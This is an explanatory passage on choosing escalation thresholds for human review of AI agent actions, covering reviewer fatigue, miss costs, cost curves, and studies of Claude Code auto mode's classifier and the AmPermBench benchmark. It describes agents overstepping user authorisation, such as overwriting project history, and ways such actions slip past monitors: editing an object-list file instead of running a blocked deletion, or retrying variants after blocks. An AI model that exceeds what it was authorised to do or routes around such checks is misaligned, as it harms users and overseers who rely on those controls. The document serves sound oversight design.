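*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) builds fatigue into the escalation rule. Its system, FALCON, decides whether the AI or a person should classify each image, based on the image and how many images the person has already handled. FALCON learns by trial and error to get as many right answers as possible while keeping the person's share of the work within set limits.

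The simulated reviewers' accuracy rises briefly as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. In the test with 100 kinds of image, it starts at 70% to 90%, peaks at 80% to 100% and eventually drops to 40% or 50%. Only images sent to the reviewer add to fatigue, and it resets at the start of each session. Averaged over all coverages, FALCON was 3 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method on the 100-category dataset, and about 1 to 1.5 points more accurate on three others.

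When the simulated person tired, dividing the work between the AI and the person did better than giving it all to either one, but this advantage disappeared when the person stayed accurate. The benefit therefore comes from the fatigue curve that Zhang and colleagues assumed. They also tried a curve based on a 1997 study, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films, and FALCON still outperformed the methods it was compared with. However, the much larger English study found no measurable decline over 200 cases. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't tested FALCON with real people.

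Turan applies the same idea to the 125 coding-agent actions. The simulated reviewer recognises every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews, and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review until reliability reaches 20%:

reliability at review *n* = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*), for *n* above *C*

| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
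|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action lets more dangerous ones through than escalating about two-thirds of them. Turan says this follows directly from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The best escalation rates also reflect the test set, in which 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, so they can't be applied to a queue where 1% of cases are failures. The assumed decline is also very steep. With *C* set to 50, a reviewer makes no errors at the 50th case but misses four out of five failures at the 90th.

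The result also depends on the order of review. Suppose three reviewers share detector B's queue, start fresh each day and tire according to this formula, with *C* set to 50. With 268 cases a day, they stop about 58 of the 70 escalated failures. If the threshold drops and they review all 1,070 cases in order of arrival, they stop about 28 of 80, because they are exhausted by the time they reach most of the failures. If they review the same 1,070 cases with the most suspicious first, they stop about 60, because the added cases come last and can't tire them before they review the more suspicious ones. However, sorting a whole day's cases means that some wait for hours.

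Adding reviewers would have a larger effect. With twelve reviewers instead of three, each would still handle about 89 cases a day, and together they would stop about 66 failures regardless of the order in which they reviewed the cases. That would be 8 more than with the original threshold, but with four times the staff. This assumes they would recognise failures just as well when failures were much rarer.

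## The cost of missed errors

Stopping more failures usually takes more reviews, so an operator has to decide how much review work preventing one failure is worth. If the operator can hire as many reviewers as needed, this amount, called the miss cost, determines whether detector A or detector B is cheaper.

### When a case is worth reviewing

Suppose each review costs 1 and each failure let through costs *m*. The day's total is:

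total cost = reviews + *m* × failures let through

If a case has a probability *r* of being a failure, letting it through costs *r* × *m* on average. Reviewing it costs 1, provided the reviewer never makes a mistake. The case is therefore worth reviewing when:

*r* × *m* > 1

With a miss cost of 20, reviewing a case has the lower expected cost when the case is more than 5% likely to be a failure. Choosing the action with the lower expected cost for each case also minimizes the total expected cost, as *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) explains. In a review queue, this holds only if there are enough reviewers for every case above the 5% threshold.

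This is Chow's rule, applied to the probability of failure. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the rule only needs probabilities accurate enough to put each case on the right side of the cutoff. If the cutoff is 5%, a case should go to review whether its true risk is 10% or 40%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of a rejection varies by case, which would suit a queue where some reviews take a minute and others an hour.

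Most suspicion scores aren't probabilities, so to apply Chow's rule, an operator can group past cases by score and calculate the share of failures in each group. In detector A's four bands, from most to least suspicious, the shares are 13%, 5.9%, 1.5% and 0.06%, so at a miss cost of 20 the first two bands are worth reviewing. Detector B's shares are 26%, 1.2%, 0.4% and 0.1%, so only its first band is worth reviewing. If the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class.

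Accurate probabilities would also help measure misses. Chow showed in 1970 that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. In a review queue, this amounts to adding up the failure probabilities of the unreviewed cases, which gives the expected number of misses without anyone checking those cases. But if the probabilities are too low, the estimate will be too, so the operator still needs to check a sample.

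Real reviewers miss some failures. If they recognise a share *q* of the failures they see, a case is worth reviewing when:

*r* × *q* × *m* > 1

At a miss cost of 20, the cutoff rises from 5% to 5.6% if reviewers recognise 90% of failures. It rises to 37% if they recognise 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did. If reviewers also wrongly stop a share *f* of sound cases, and each wrongful stop costs *s*, the right-hand side becomes 1 + (1 − *r*) × *f* × *s*.

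When the reviewer replaces the AI's answer instead of approving or stopping it, the system should defer only if the reviewer's accuracy exceeds the AI's by at least the cost of a review, according to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026). This rule assumes that all errors cost 1. The paper also describes how including the review cost when training the AI can make the AI worse at its own task. One remedy is to add the deferral rule after training.

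### Which detector is cheaper

The table shows each detector's lowest total cost if reviewers are perfect and can review any number of cases.

| Miss cost | Reviews a day, A | Total cost, A | Reviews a day, B | Total cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 500 | 268 | 418 |
| 20 | 1,070 | 1,470 | 268 | 868 |
| 50 | 1,070 | 2,070 | 268 | 1,768 |
| 100 | 2,075 | 2,575 | 1,070 | 3,070 |
| 500 | 2,075 | 4,575 | 5,045 | 7,545 |
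| 2,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

When a miss costs less than about 4 reviews, reviewing nothing is cheapest with either detector. Between about 4 and 72 reviews, B is cheaper, and between about 72 and 1,585, A is cheaper. Above that, escalating everything is cheapest with either detector. If a review takes five minutes, 72 reviews take six hours, so the operator has to judge whether preventing an average failure is worth six hours of someone's time.

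Imperfect reviewers have the same effect on this comparison as a lower miss cost, because each escalation prevents less harm. If reviewers recognise 90% of failures with either detector, the crossover rises from 72 to about 80. Even if people review every case, they miss 10 of the 100 failures, so no threshold can remove the cost of those misses.

If the team can do only 300 reviews a day, B lets through 30 failures and A lets through 66, so B is cheaper whenever the miss cost is high enough to justify any reviews. The miss cost then matters mainly for staffing. At a miss cost of 100, one extra review prevents harm worth 5.9 reviews on average with A and 1.2 with B, so an operator who has to use A has a much stronger reason to hire more reviewers.

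### Failures of unequal severity

So far every failure has had the same cost. Suppose instead that 95 of the day's 100 failures would each cost as much as 10 reviews if missed, and the other 5 would each cost as much as 1,000. The total cost of missing all 100 would then equal that of 5,950 reviews. A detector that catches the 95 minor failures and misses the 5 grave ones has a catch rate of 95%, but the failures it misses account for 84% of the total cost.

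Severity can also reverse the comparison at 300 reviews, so the detector that catches more failures may prevent less harm. If A's 34 catches include the five grave failures and B's 70 include none, A's missed failures cost 660 and B's cost 5,250.

*Severity-weighted risk* replaces the count with a sum:

severity-weighted risk = total cost of the failures let through / number of cases

To minimise the harm from missed errors, reviewers should start with the cases that have the highest expected harm, which may not be the ones with the highest suspicion scores. For example, they should review a command with a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm (an expected harm of 10) before one with a 50% chance of causing 10 units (an expected harm of 5).

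Several standard metrics can account for severity. In AUROC, for example, each failure can be weighted by its cost. The metric is then the probability that a failure drawn with those weights ranks above a random sound case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, use this kind of weighting to evaluate fraud classifiers and show that the weighted error rate equals the expected cost of errors divided by the average cost per case. If a detector ranks the 95 minor failures above every sound case but ranks the 5 grave ones at random, its ordinary AUROC is 0.975 and its weighted AUROC is 0.58.

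Generalized risk and AUGRC can use costs in the same way. Instead of FPR95, an operator could report the false-alarm rate at which the detector catches 95% of the harm. Risk-coverage curves can use other measures of loss too. For models that predict numbers, Hendrickx and colleagues note that researchers often plot the mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight. However, area metrics weighted by severity still include irrelevant thresholds.

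Weighted metrics are also less precise, because a few cases dominate them. Each grave failure in the example accounts for 17% of the total harm. Even if a detector catches all five in a test, its true catch rate for grave failures could plausibly be as low as 55%.

### Grading harm from 0 to 10

Severity weights have to come from somebody's judgement. When Anthropic re-graded flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, it used a model and two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how severe the harm was:

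| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible, confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Damage to a production system | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of a company's source code |

The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Together, the two scales separated a deletion the user ordered from one the agent chose. Unrequested harm graded 7 or higher, which counted as severe, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatically checked ones. The manual sessions also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

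The groups were not randomised. Anthropic graded only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data, so the percentages aren't rates for ordinary use. If the safety systems flagged automatically checked sessions three times as often as manual ones, severe harm would be slightly more common in the automatically checked group overall.

The grades can't be used directly as the cost of a miss either. A 10 is presumably far more than 10/7 as bad as a 7, and a single leak of a company's source code could do more harm than many deleted database rows. To calculate expected harm, an operator would have to assign a cost to each grade, and two operators could reasonably choose very different costs.

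### Cost curves and net benefit

When the cost of a miss is uncertain, an operator can plot a detector's performance over a range of possible costs. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) compares in detail the two common ways to do this.

A *cost curve* plots expected loss against the *cost proportion*, *C*, which is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. In a review queue, a false alarm costs one review. Missing a failure costs *m* − 1 more than catching it, because catching it also takes a review. *C* is therefore 1/*m*, the same as the cutoff in the rule for reviewing. In the version that Millard and colleagues use:

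loss = 2 × [(1 − *C*) × base rate × (1 − catch rate) + *C* × (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

Each threshold gives a straight line, and the lowest line at each value of *C* shows the detector's lowest achievable loss. At a miss cost of 20 (*C* = 0.05), the loss is 0.0137 for A and 0.0077 for B. At a miss cost of 100 (*C* = 0.01), it is 0.0050 for A and 0.0059 for B.

The lowest lines assume that the operator always finds the best threshold. A *Brier curve* instead treats the detector's probabilities as accurate and sets the threshold equal to *C*. The gap between this curve and the lowest lines is the cost of inaccurate probabilities. The area under the Brier curve is the Brier score, a common measure of probability accuracy. This area is a poor guide for grave failures because every miss cost above 20 falls within the first 5% of the horizontal axis.

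The ROC diagram can show the same trade-off. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* uses straight lines that join points of equal expected cost. In the example, their slope is 99/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the miss cost, so it is about 5.2 at a miss cost of 20 and 1 at 100. The best operating point is where the highest such line touches the curve. A steep line touches A's curve at a false-alarm rate of 10% and B's at 2%, while a flatter one touches both at higher false-alarm rates.

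Medical researchers use the version called *decision-curve analysis*. According to *Decision curve analysis*, it dates from 2006 and uses a *threshold probability*, *t*, the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor or patient would choose to intervene. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives *t* from the loss *L* caused by treating a healthy person and the profit *P* from treating a sick one. Treatment is worthwhile when the expected profit exceeds the expected loss, which happens when the probability of disease is above *t* = *L*/(*L* + *P*). A threshold of 10% therefore means accepting nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

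The same ratio sets the weight of false positives in the *net benefit*:

net benefit = true positives / *N* − [*t* / (1 − *t*)] × false positives / *N*

where *N* is the number of cases. For a review queue, *t* is again 1/*m*. At a miss cost of 20, A's net benefit is equivalent to catching 28 failures a day with no false alarms, and B's to catching 60. At 100, the figures are 75 for A and 70 for B.

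A decision curve plots a model's net benefit for every plausible *t*, alongside those of treating everyone and treating no one. The model is useful only where it beats both. In the example, 1 case in 100 is a failure, so reviewing everything and reviewing nothing are equally good when one miss is as bad as 100 reviews.

Net benefit can settle comparisons when other metrics conflict. *Decision curve analysis* cites two models that predict prostate biopsy results. One ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61, but its probabilities were less accurate. A doctor cannot tell from either fact alone which model leads to better decisions.

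Millard and colleagues prove that net benefit and Brier loss always favour the same model at a given threshold. Adding either one up across thresholds requires further assumptions. Net benefit counts a missed case as equally bad at every threshold, which is often wrong. In prostate screening, for example, younger patients get lower thresholds partly because they have more years of life to lose. An operator who uses one threshold for deleting directories and another for renaming files would have the same problem, and should add up the actual costs instead.

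### A better AUROC at a higher cost

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether ranking errors better also lowers costs. A classifier uses weather and river measurements to predict whether a stretch of the Columbia River is above 18°C, which can harm salmon. Each day, the system either accepts the prediction or sends it to a simulated expert. Yu and colleagues set the cost of a missed warm day at 100 times that of a review, and the cost of a false alarm at 3 times that of a review, only as an illustration.

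Since the two errors differ so much in cost, there are two cutoffs. A prediction of safe water is worth reviewing if it is more than 1% likely to be wrong, but a prediction of warm water only if it is more than 33% likely to be wrong. Yu and colleagues compared Chow's rule, based on the classifier's own confidence, with a model trained to estimate the risk of error from six kinds of signal. These are the results for 1,208 test days with a perfect reviewer:

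| Policy | AUROC | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule with simple confidence | 0.869 | 31% | 0.416 |
| Trained risk model | 0.889 | 44% | 0.567 |
| No reviews, warm-water cutoff adjusted for costs | not applicable | 0% | 0.596 |

The risk model ranked errors better but cost 36% more. Nearly all of the extra cost came from unnecessary reviews. The model had to detect risks of around 1%, but it was trained on only 1,195 days, about 98 of which contained errors. The risk model also did little better than a system that used no reviewers and predicted warm water more readily.

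But when Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 other classifiers, the risk model was cheaper than simple confidence for six of them. A much simpler model, which only recalibrated the classifier's confidence for each kind of prediction, did about as well on average. The test was also small for such a high miss cost, since one more missed day would have added 0.08 to a policy's daily cost.

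The benefit of review depended heavily on the cost of a miss. Reviewing the cases chosen by the risk model cost slightly more than using the classifier alone when a miss cost as much as 5 reviews. It cost 19% less when a miss cost as much as 10 reviews, and 78% less at 100.

Accuracy was a poor guide to cost. Reviewers who were right only 70% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 84.2%, but also lowered the cost from about 2.6 to 1.6 a day. The published figures imply that missed warm days fell from about 30 to 9, while false alarms, which cost much less, roughly tripled. Even so, adjusting the cutoff without any reviewers would have cost far less than using these reviewers.

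### Unequal costs with limited reviewers

Yu and colleagues' cost rule assumes that someone is free to review every case that deserves it. Alves and colleagues' system, DeCCaF, accounts for both unequal error costs and fixed limits on each reviewer's workload. It distributes alerts about possibly fraudulent bank-account applications among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. First it estimates how likely each is to decide a given alert correctly, giving more weight to costly errors. Then it looks for the best assignment of a whole batch within everyone's limits.

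Planning a whole batch has an advantage over sending each alert to the best available analyst, because that analyst's time may be more useful on a later case. Workload limits apply to each batch separately, since a workload that is reasonable over a month can still be too much on one day.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on six combinations of alert volume and cost ratio. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, and in five of the six combinations it was clearly better than a method that assigned alerts one at a time. The exception was one of the two combinations with the highest miss cost, where a missed fraud cost 88 times as much as a wrongly rejected application, and in that case DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. At that cost ratio, its estimates of which analysts would be right were worse than chance. The analysts were simulated, so the size of the saving may not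 carry over to a real team.

They also argue against training the AI and the deferral rule together. An AI trained that way can fail to learn the cases likely to be deferred, and would do badly on them if no reviewers were available.

Later work looks at how to put a price on limited capacity. Wu and colleagues prove that the best long-run policy subtracts a fixed "shadow price" from each person's or model's expected accuracy, which their penalty for overuse approximates. For a review queue, the equivalent rule is to review a case when:

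*r* × *q* × *m* > 1 + shadow price

The shadow price is what one extra review would save beyond its own cost. With perfect reviewers, 300 reviews a day and a miss cost of 100, it is 4.9 for detector A and 0.2 for B. In the policy Saketos and colleagues propose, the shadow price rises with the backlog. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) considers the cost of consulting experts while the system is still learning whom to ask.

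### When nobody knows the miss cost

All of these methods require a cost for a missed error, and critics object that nobody knows that cost. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* argues that profit and loss are unknown in most applications and that "it is impossible to measure them". Some operators would also deny that a privacy breach and five minutes of a reviewer's time can be measured in the same units.

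One response is to limit the number of errors instead of assigning costs to them. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues) does this for self-driving cars because the costs are hard to define. The method lets the user cap one kind of error, for example by allowing at most 1% of objects to go undetected, and then minimises the other kind.

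Setting a required catch rate avoids stating a miss cost but still implies one, which even people who object to such a number may want to know. Suppose an operator requires detector B to catch 95% of failures instead of 80%. That takes 3,975 more reviews a day and catches 15 more failures, so the operator is acting as if catching each failure were worth at least 265 reviews.

A better reply to the objection is that a rough range is often enough. Anyone who thinks a miss costs between 10 and 50 reviews should prefer B, and anyone who thinks it costs between 100 and 1,000 should prefer A if there are enough reviewers. Medical researchers choose ranges in a similar way. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* calculates net benefit at threshold probabilities from 5% to 20%, which correspond to miss costs from 20 down to 5. These thresholds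 are above the usual rate of bleeding after the operation but below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable.

A range also shows how much a result depends on the assumptions. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, estimates that a monitor for a small language model would reduce the cost of errors from $1,000 to $8.96 per 1,000 queries. The estimate assumes that 2% of answers are wrong, a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm costs $0.42. At $50 per missed error, the total can be that low only if the monitor catches more than 99% of errors. Munigety found that the best way to combine two monitors depended on the error rate and the ratio of the costs.

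An operator who can say only that a miss costs between 20 and 200 reviews can't tell which detector has the lower expected cost, because that range includes the crossover point. At 20, A costs the equivalent of about 600 more reviews a day than B, and at 200, B costs about 2,000 more than A. A cautious operator might choose A to avoid the larger loss, but that choice depends on the operator's tolerance for risk and doesn't follow from the expected cost.

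The reply is weakest for rare catastrophes. Suppose missing an ordinary failure costs as much as 20 reviews, but one of the year's 36,500 failures is a catastrophe. If missing it costs as much as a million reviews, the average cost of a miss rises to about 47 reviews and B is still cheaper. At ten million, the average is about 294 and A is cheaper. Few people could confidently say which figure is closer, or whether such a failure happens once a year or once in ten years. The averages also assume that each detector catches catastrophes as often as other failures, and there may be no past examples to test this.

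The rule for reviewing also becomes impractical when a failure would be catastrophic. If one failure is as bad as having to do a million reviews, a case is worth reviewing when the chance of that failure is above one in a million. To be 95% confident that the risk in some group of cases is below that level, someone would have to check about three million of them and find no failures. Even reviewing every case would let a tenth of the catastrophes through if reviewers recognise 90% of failures. For some actions, a flat prohibition is easier to justify than any threshold. For example, Anthropic's automated check is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to outsiders.

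## Choosing an operating point for escalation

An operator who can't estimate the cost of a catastrophe still has to set a threshold. The four usual rules are to fill the review budget, cap the false-alarm rate, guarantee a catch rate, or minimise expected cost. For detectors A and B, these rules result in between 268 and 5,045 reviews a day, and which detector is better depends on the rule.

### Four rules for setting a threshold

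*Filling the review budget* is the easiest method to apply. The operator ranks the cases by suspicion score and reviews as many as the staff can handle, which needs no labels, probabilities or costs. But if the AI gets worse, the number of missed failures can rise sharply while the queue looks normal, so in high-stakes work this method is safe only if someone measures missed failures separately.

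*Capping the false-alarm rate* requires only a sample of sound cases. It suits alarms that interrupt the AI because it limits how much sound work they disrupt. But it doesn't guarantee that the alarms will catch failures, and one of Gao's monitors stayed within its cap but caught none.

When errors are serious, people usually want a *guaranteed catch rate*. Guaranteeing one requires labelled failures, and the operator has to accept whatever workload results. This works best if the system holds each escalated action until someone reviews it, so that a long queue delays work instead of letting failures through. The guarantee no longer holds once the AI starts to fail in new ways.

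*Minimising expected cost* requires an estimate of what a miss costs and a reasonably accurate probability of failure for cases near the cutoff. OpenAI applies a version of this rule to automated code review, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5-Codex*. A comment is worth showing to a programmer if the expected saving from a correct comment exceeds the cost of checking it plus the expected cost of a false alarm. The rule is least reliable for catastrophes, because both the cost and the probability are guesses.

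| Rule | Reviews a day, A | Failures escalated, A | Reviews a day, B | Failures escalated, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a budget of 300 reviews | 300 | 34 | 300 | 70 |
| Cap the false-alarm rate at 5% | 544 | 49 | 569 | 74 |
| Catch 95% of failures | 2,075 | 95 | 5,045 | 95 |
| Minimise cost, miss cost of 20 | 1,070 | 80 | 268 | 70 |
| Minimise cost, miss cost of 100 | 2,075 | 95 | 1,070 | 80 |

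B is the better choice under the budget, under the cap and at a miss cost of 20, while A is better for a 95% catch rate and at a miss cost of 100. Most of these workloads exceed the capacity of a team that can do 300 reviews, so an operator may need a rule based on costs or a catch rate to decide how many people to hire, and the budget rule to run the queue each day.

If the operator can't hire more reviewers and the failures are too serious to let through, the AI has to take fewer actions. With a threshold that catches 95% of failures, 300 reviews a day are enough for about 1,450 actions with detector A and about 600 with detector B, instead of 10,000.

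### Setting the threshold from data

The simplest way to be 95% confident that a threshold flags at most 5% of sound cases is to score *m* known sound cases and escalate only cases that score above all of them.

Consider the most suspicious 5% of all sound cases. If at least one of the *m* cases belongs to this group, the threshold is high enough, and the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The method fails only if all *m* cases come from the other 95%, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. The operator therefore needs:

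0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so *m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The smallest whole number is 59. The same calculation gives 29 sound cases for a 10% limit, 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit.

Fifty-nine sound cases are enough to certify a threshold, but that threshold, the highest of the 59 scores, is usually much higher than necessary. On average, it flags only 1.7% of sound cases. Detector B would then catch about 42% of failures on average, compared with 74% at a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. Detector A would catch 21% instead of 49%. With more data, the operator can use a lower score. Gao had 372 sound cases for the refusal monitors and could set the 5% threshold at the twelfth-highest score.

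The cases must also be independent, so 59 steps from one task don't count as 59 cases. Gao's web-task setting had only 23 independent groups of sound tasks, too few even for a 10% limit. A monitor without a threshold raises no alarms, and Gao rightly does not report that as a false-alarm rate of zero.

An operator can certify a catch rate in the same way, by scoring known failures and escalating every case that scores at or above the lowest of them. Certifying a 95% catch rate takes 59 independent failures, and certifying 99% takes 299. If 1% of cases are failures, finding 59 of them by random checks takes about 5,900 reviews, compared with about 60 reviews to find 59 sound cases. The threshold would also be so low that the operator would escalate, on average, about 75% of sound cases with A and 84% with B.

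### Why thresholds drift

A certified threshold is reliable only while new cases resemble the ones used to set it. In Gao's test with planted instructions, thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced false-alarm rates of 18.7% for a monitor of the model's activations and 20.0% for one that also used the visible text. Gao had set the thresholds with 100 sound cases, which gave 95% confidence that the true rate was below 8.9%. If the test cases had come from the same population, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%.

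The test cases were therefore probably different in some way. They involved different user tasks, and the false-alarm rate varied by task, so a change in the mix of tasks is enough to change the overall rate. At the stricter 5% setting, for example, a monitor without access to the activations flagged 14% of sound cases in tasks that used Slack, but under 3% overall.

An update to the AI, new users or a new kind of attack could have the same effect. Even without drift, the 95% confidence applies to each threshold separately, so an operator who sets a new threshold every week could expect to exceed the limit in up to two or three weeks of the year.

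A rise in false alarms is easier to notice than a fall in the catch rate. If B's false-alarm rate doubled from 2% to 4%, reviewers would get 198 more cases a day. If its catch rate halved from 70% to 35%, the queue would shrink from 268 cases a day to 233, which could look like an improvement.

### Two stages in Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic had to choose an operating point for *auto mode*, the automated check it compared with 1,053 testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March 2026 version. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier, and keeps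 out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page.

The classifier works in two stages. The first stage gives an immediate yes or no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. The second stage reasons before it decides, but it examines only what the first has flagged, so it can cancel blocks but not add any.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
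|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An "overeager" action is an attempt by the agent to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about a ninth of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't authorised the agent to overwrite the project's history.

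If 1 action in 1,000 is a failure, the second stage is worthwhile as long as a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. A false block here usually makes the agent retry once and takes none of a person's time, so for commands that could destroy a production database, the first stage alone may well be the better operating point.

Having human reviewers check the actions that the second stage clears would be inefficient. At a base rate of 1%, they would find about one failure in every 78 of these actions, hardly better than picking actions at random.

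These miss rates are based on 52 actions. A miss rate of 17% means 9 misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. With three or four misses, the true rate could be from about 1% to 19%. The second stage can't reduce misses, so the direction of the difference is certain, but its size isn't.

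The 52 actions also include only those that an employee refused or later reported. Actions that nobody noticed might be harder for the classifier to catch too. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on the same 52 actions, which probably makes its miss rate look better than it is.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and asks a person. If no person is available, it ends the session. Because escalation depends on repeated blocks, a single attempt at something disastrous doesn't reach a person, whether the classifier blocks it or misses it.

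The rule also gives a determined agent several attempts. If each variant of a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that one got through before three consecutive blocks would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Similar variants would probably get similar verdicts, which would bring the figure closer to 17%.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It repeated this advice in August, in the article that reported how few dangerous commands its testers stopped. The advice is consistent with that result if people reviewing production changes are much more careful than the testers were, which an operator should check before relying on human review. Auto mode has since become the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code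 Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### A test with far more misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old code branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. Each request is reasonable but can be vague about what it covers. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a similar job belongs to someone else.

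| | Anthropic's test | AmPermBench |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 52 | 142 |
| Source | Real sessions of Anthropic employees | Invented requests in a simulated workplace |
| Selection | Actions that someone refused or reported | Every action that changed something |
| Definition of unsafe | Overeager, in an employee's judgement | Affects anything outside a fixed list of permitted targets |
| Misses | 17% | 81% |
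| False alarms | 0.4%, on separate ordinary traffic | 20%, on the same requests |

Ji and colleagues say that the two miss rates aren't comparable, because AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier often can't know who owns a job on this benchmark, because it doesn't see the output of the agent's tools. Some of the unsafe actions may also be harmless in practice, since touching any unlisted target counts as unsafe.

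Auto mode blocked 19% of the unsafe actions and 20% of the safe ones, so blocking one action in five at random would have done about as well. The result varied by task. For cancelling jobs, auto mode did clearly better than chance, blocking 47% of unsafe actions and 11% of safe ones.

When requests concerned production systems or other high-impact targets, the classifier flagged them more readily but was no better at distinguishing which ones to flag. Misses fell from 88% to 75%, while false alarms rose from 9% to 35%. Making the same detector stricter may therefore not give an operator better protection for production systems.

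Part of the problem was that the classifier never saw 37% of the actions, because they were edits to project files. When an agent couldn't find the command for deleting a stored object, it often edited the file that listed the objects, which had the same effect. For any detector:

overall catch rate = share of failures scored × catch rate among those scored

In this test, the classifier checked only 64% of the unsafe actions and caught 30% of those, or 19% of the total. OpenAI acknowledges that its Auto-review has a similar limit, since it evaluates only requests to cross a boundary. But unchecked edits explain only some of the misses, because the classifier also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check.

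The study ran each request once, with one model, in April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, so the current miss rate may be lower.

### Separate thresholds for grave failures

An operator can use different thresholds for different actions. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) recommends two operating points for models that supervise AI agents during authorised hacking tests. One keeps the burden of checking low, and the other favours a high catch rate for high-stakes work. The paper's best model had an F1 of 0.66 at finding actions outside the agreed scope. Agreement between the human experts corresponded to an F1 of 0.78, which is a realistic ceiling for any model tested against their labels.

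The operator can also require a review of every irreversible action, whatever its suspicion score. In the earlier example, 5 of the day's 100 failures each cost as much as 1,000 reviews, and the other 95 each cost as much as 10. Suppose simple rules can identify 200 actions a day as irreversible, including all five of the most costly failures. Reviewers examine all 200 and spend the remaining 100 reviews on the most suspicious of the other actions.

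| With 300 reviews a day | Failures escalated | Cost of failures let through |
|---|---|---|
| A, one threshold | 34 | 3,910 |
| B, one threshold | 70 | 1,760 |
| A, irreversible actions first | 18 | 820 |
| B, irreversible actions first | 31 | 690 |

The first two rows assume that the detectors catch grave failures as often as minor ones. With mandatory review, B escalates fewer than half as many failures, but the cost of its misses falls by about 60%. The choice between A and B also matters much less, because neither has to find the grave failures.

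The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see, which is doubtful when only 5 of 200 mandatory reviews contain one. If reviewers recognise 90% of failures in B's ordinary queue, the change prevents more harm only if they recognise at least 71% in the mandatory reviews. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and building deliberate pauses into the process, and these measures are probably most worthwhile for the mandatory reviews.

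The rules that identify irreversible actions can also fail. A rule that looks for deletion commands would miss an agent that edits a list of stored objects instead. A user's past approvals should not loosen the rules either, since people may approve by habit. *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in, skips some approvals for users who nearly always say yes, but requires approval for security-sensitive files regardless of the user's preference.

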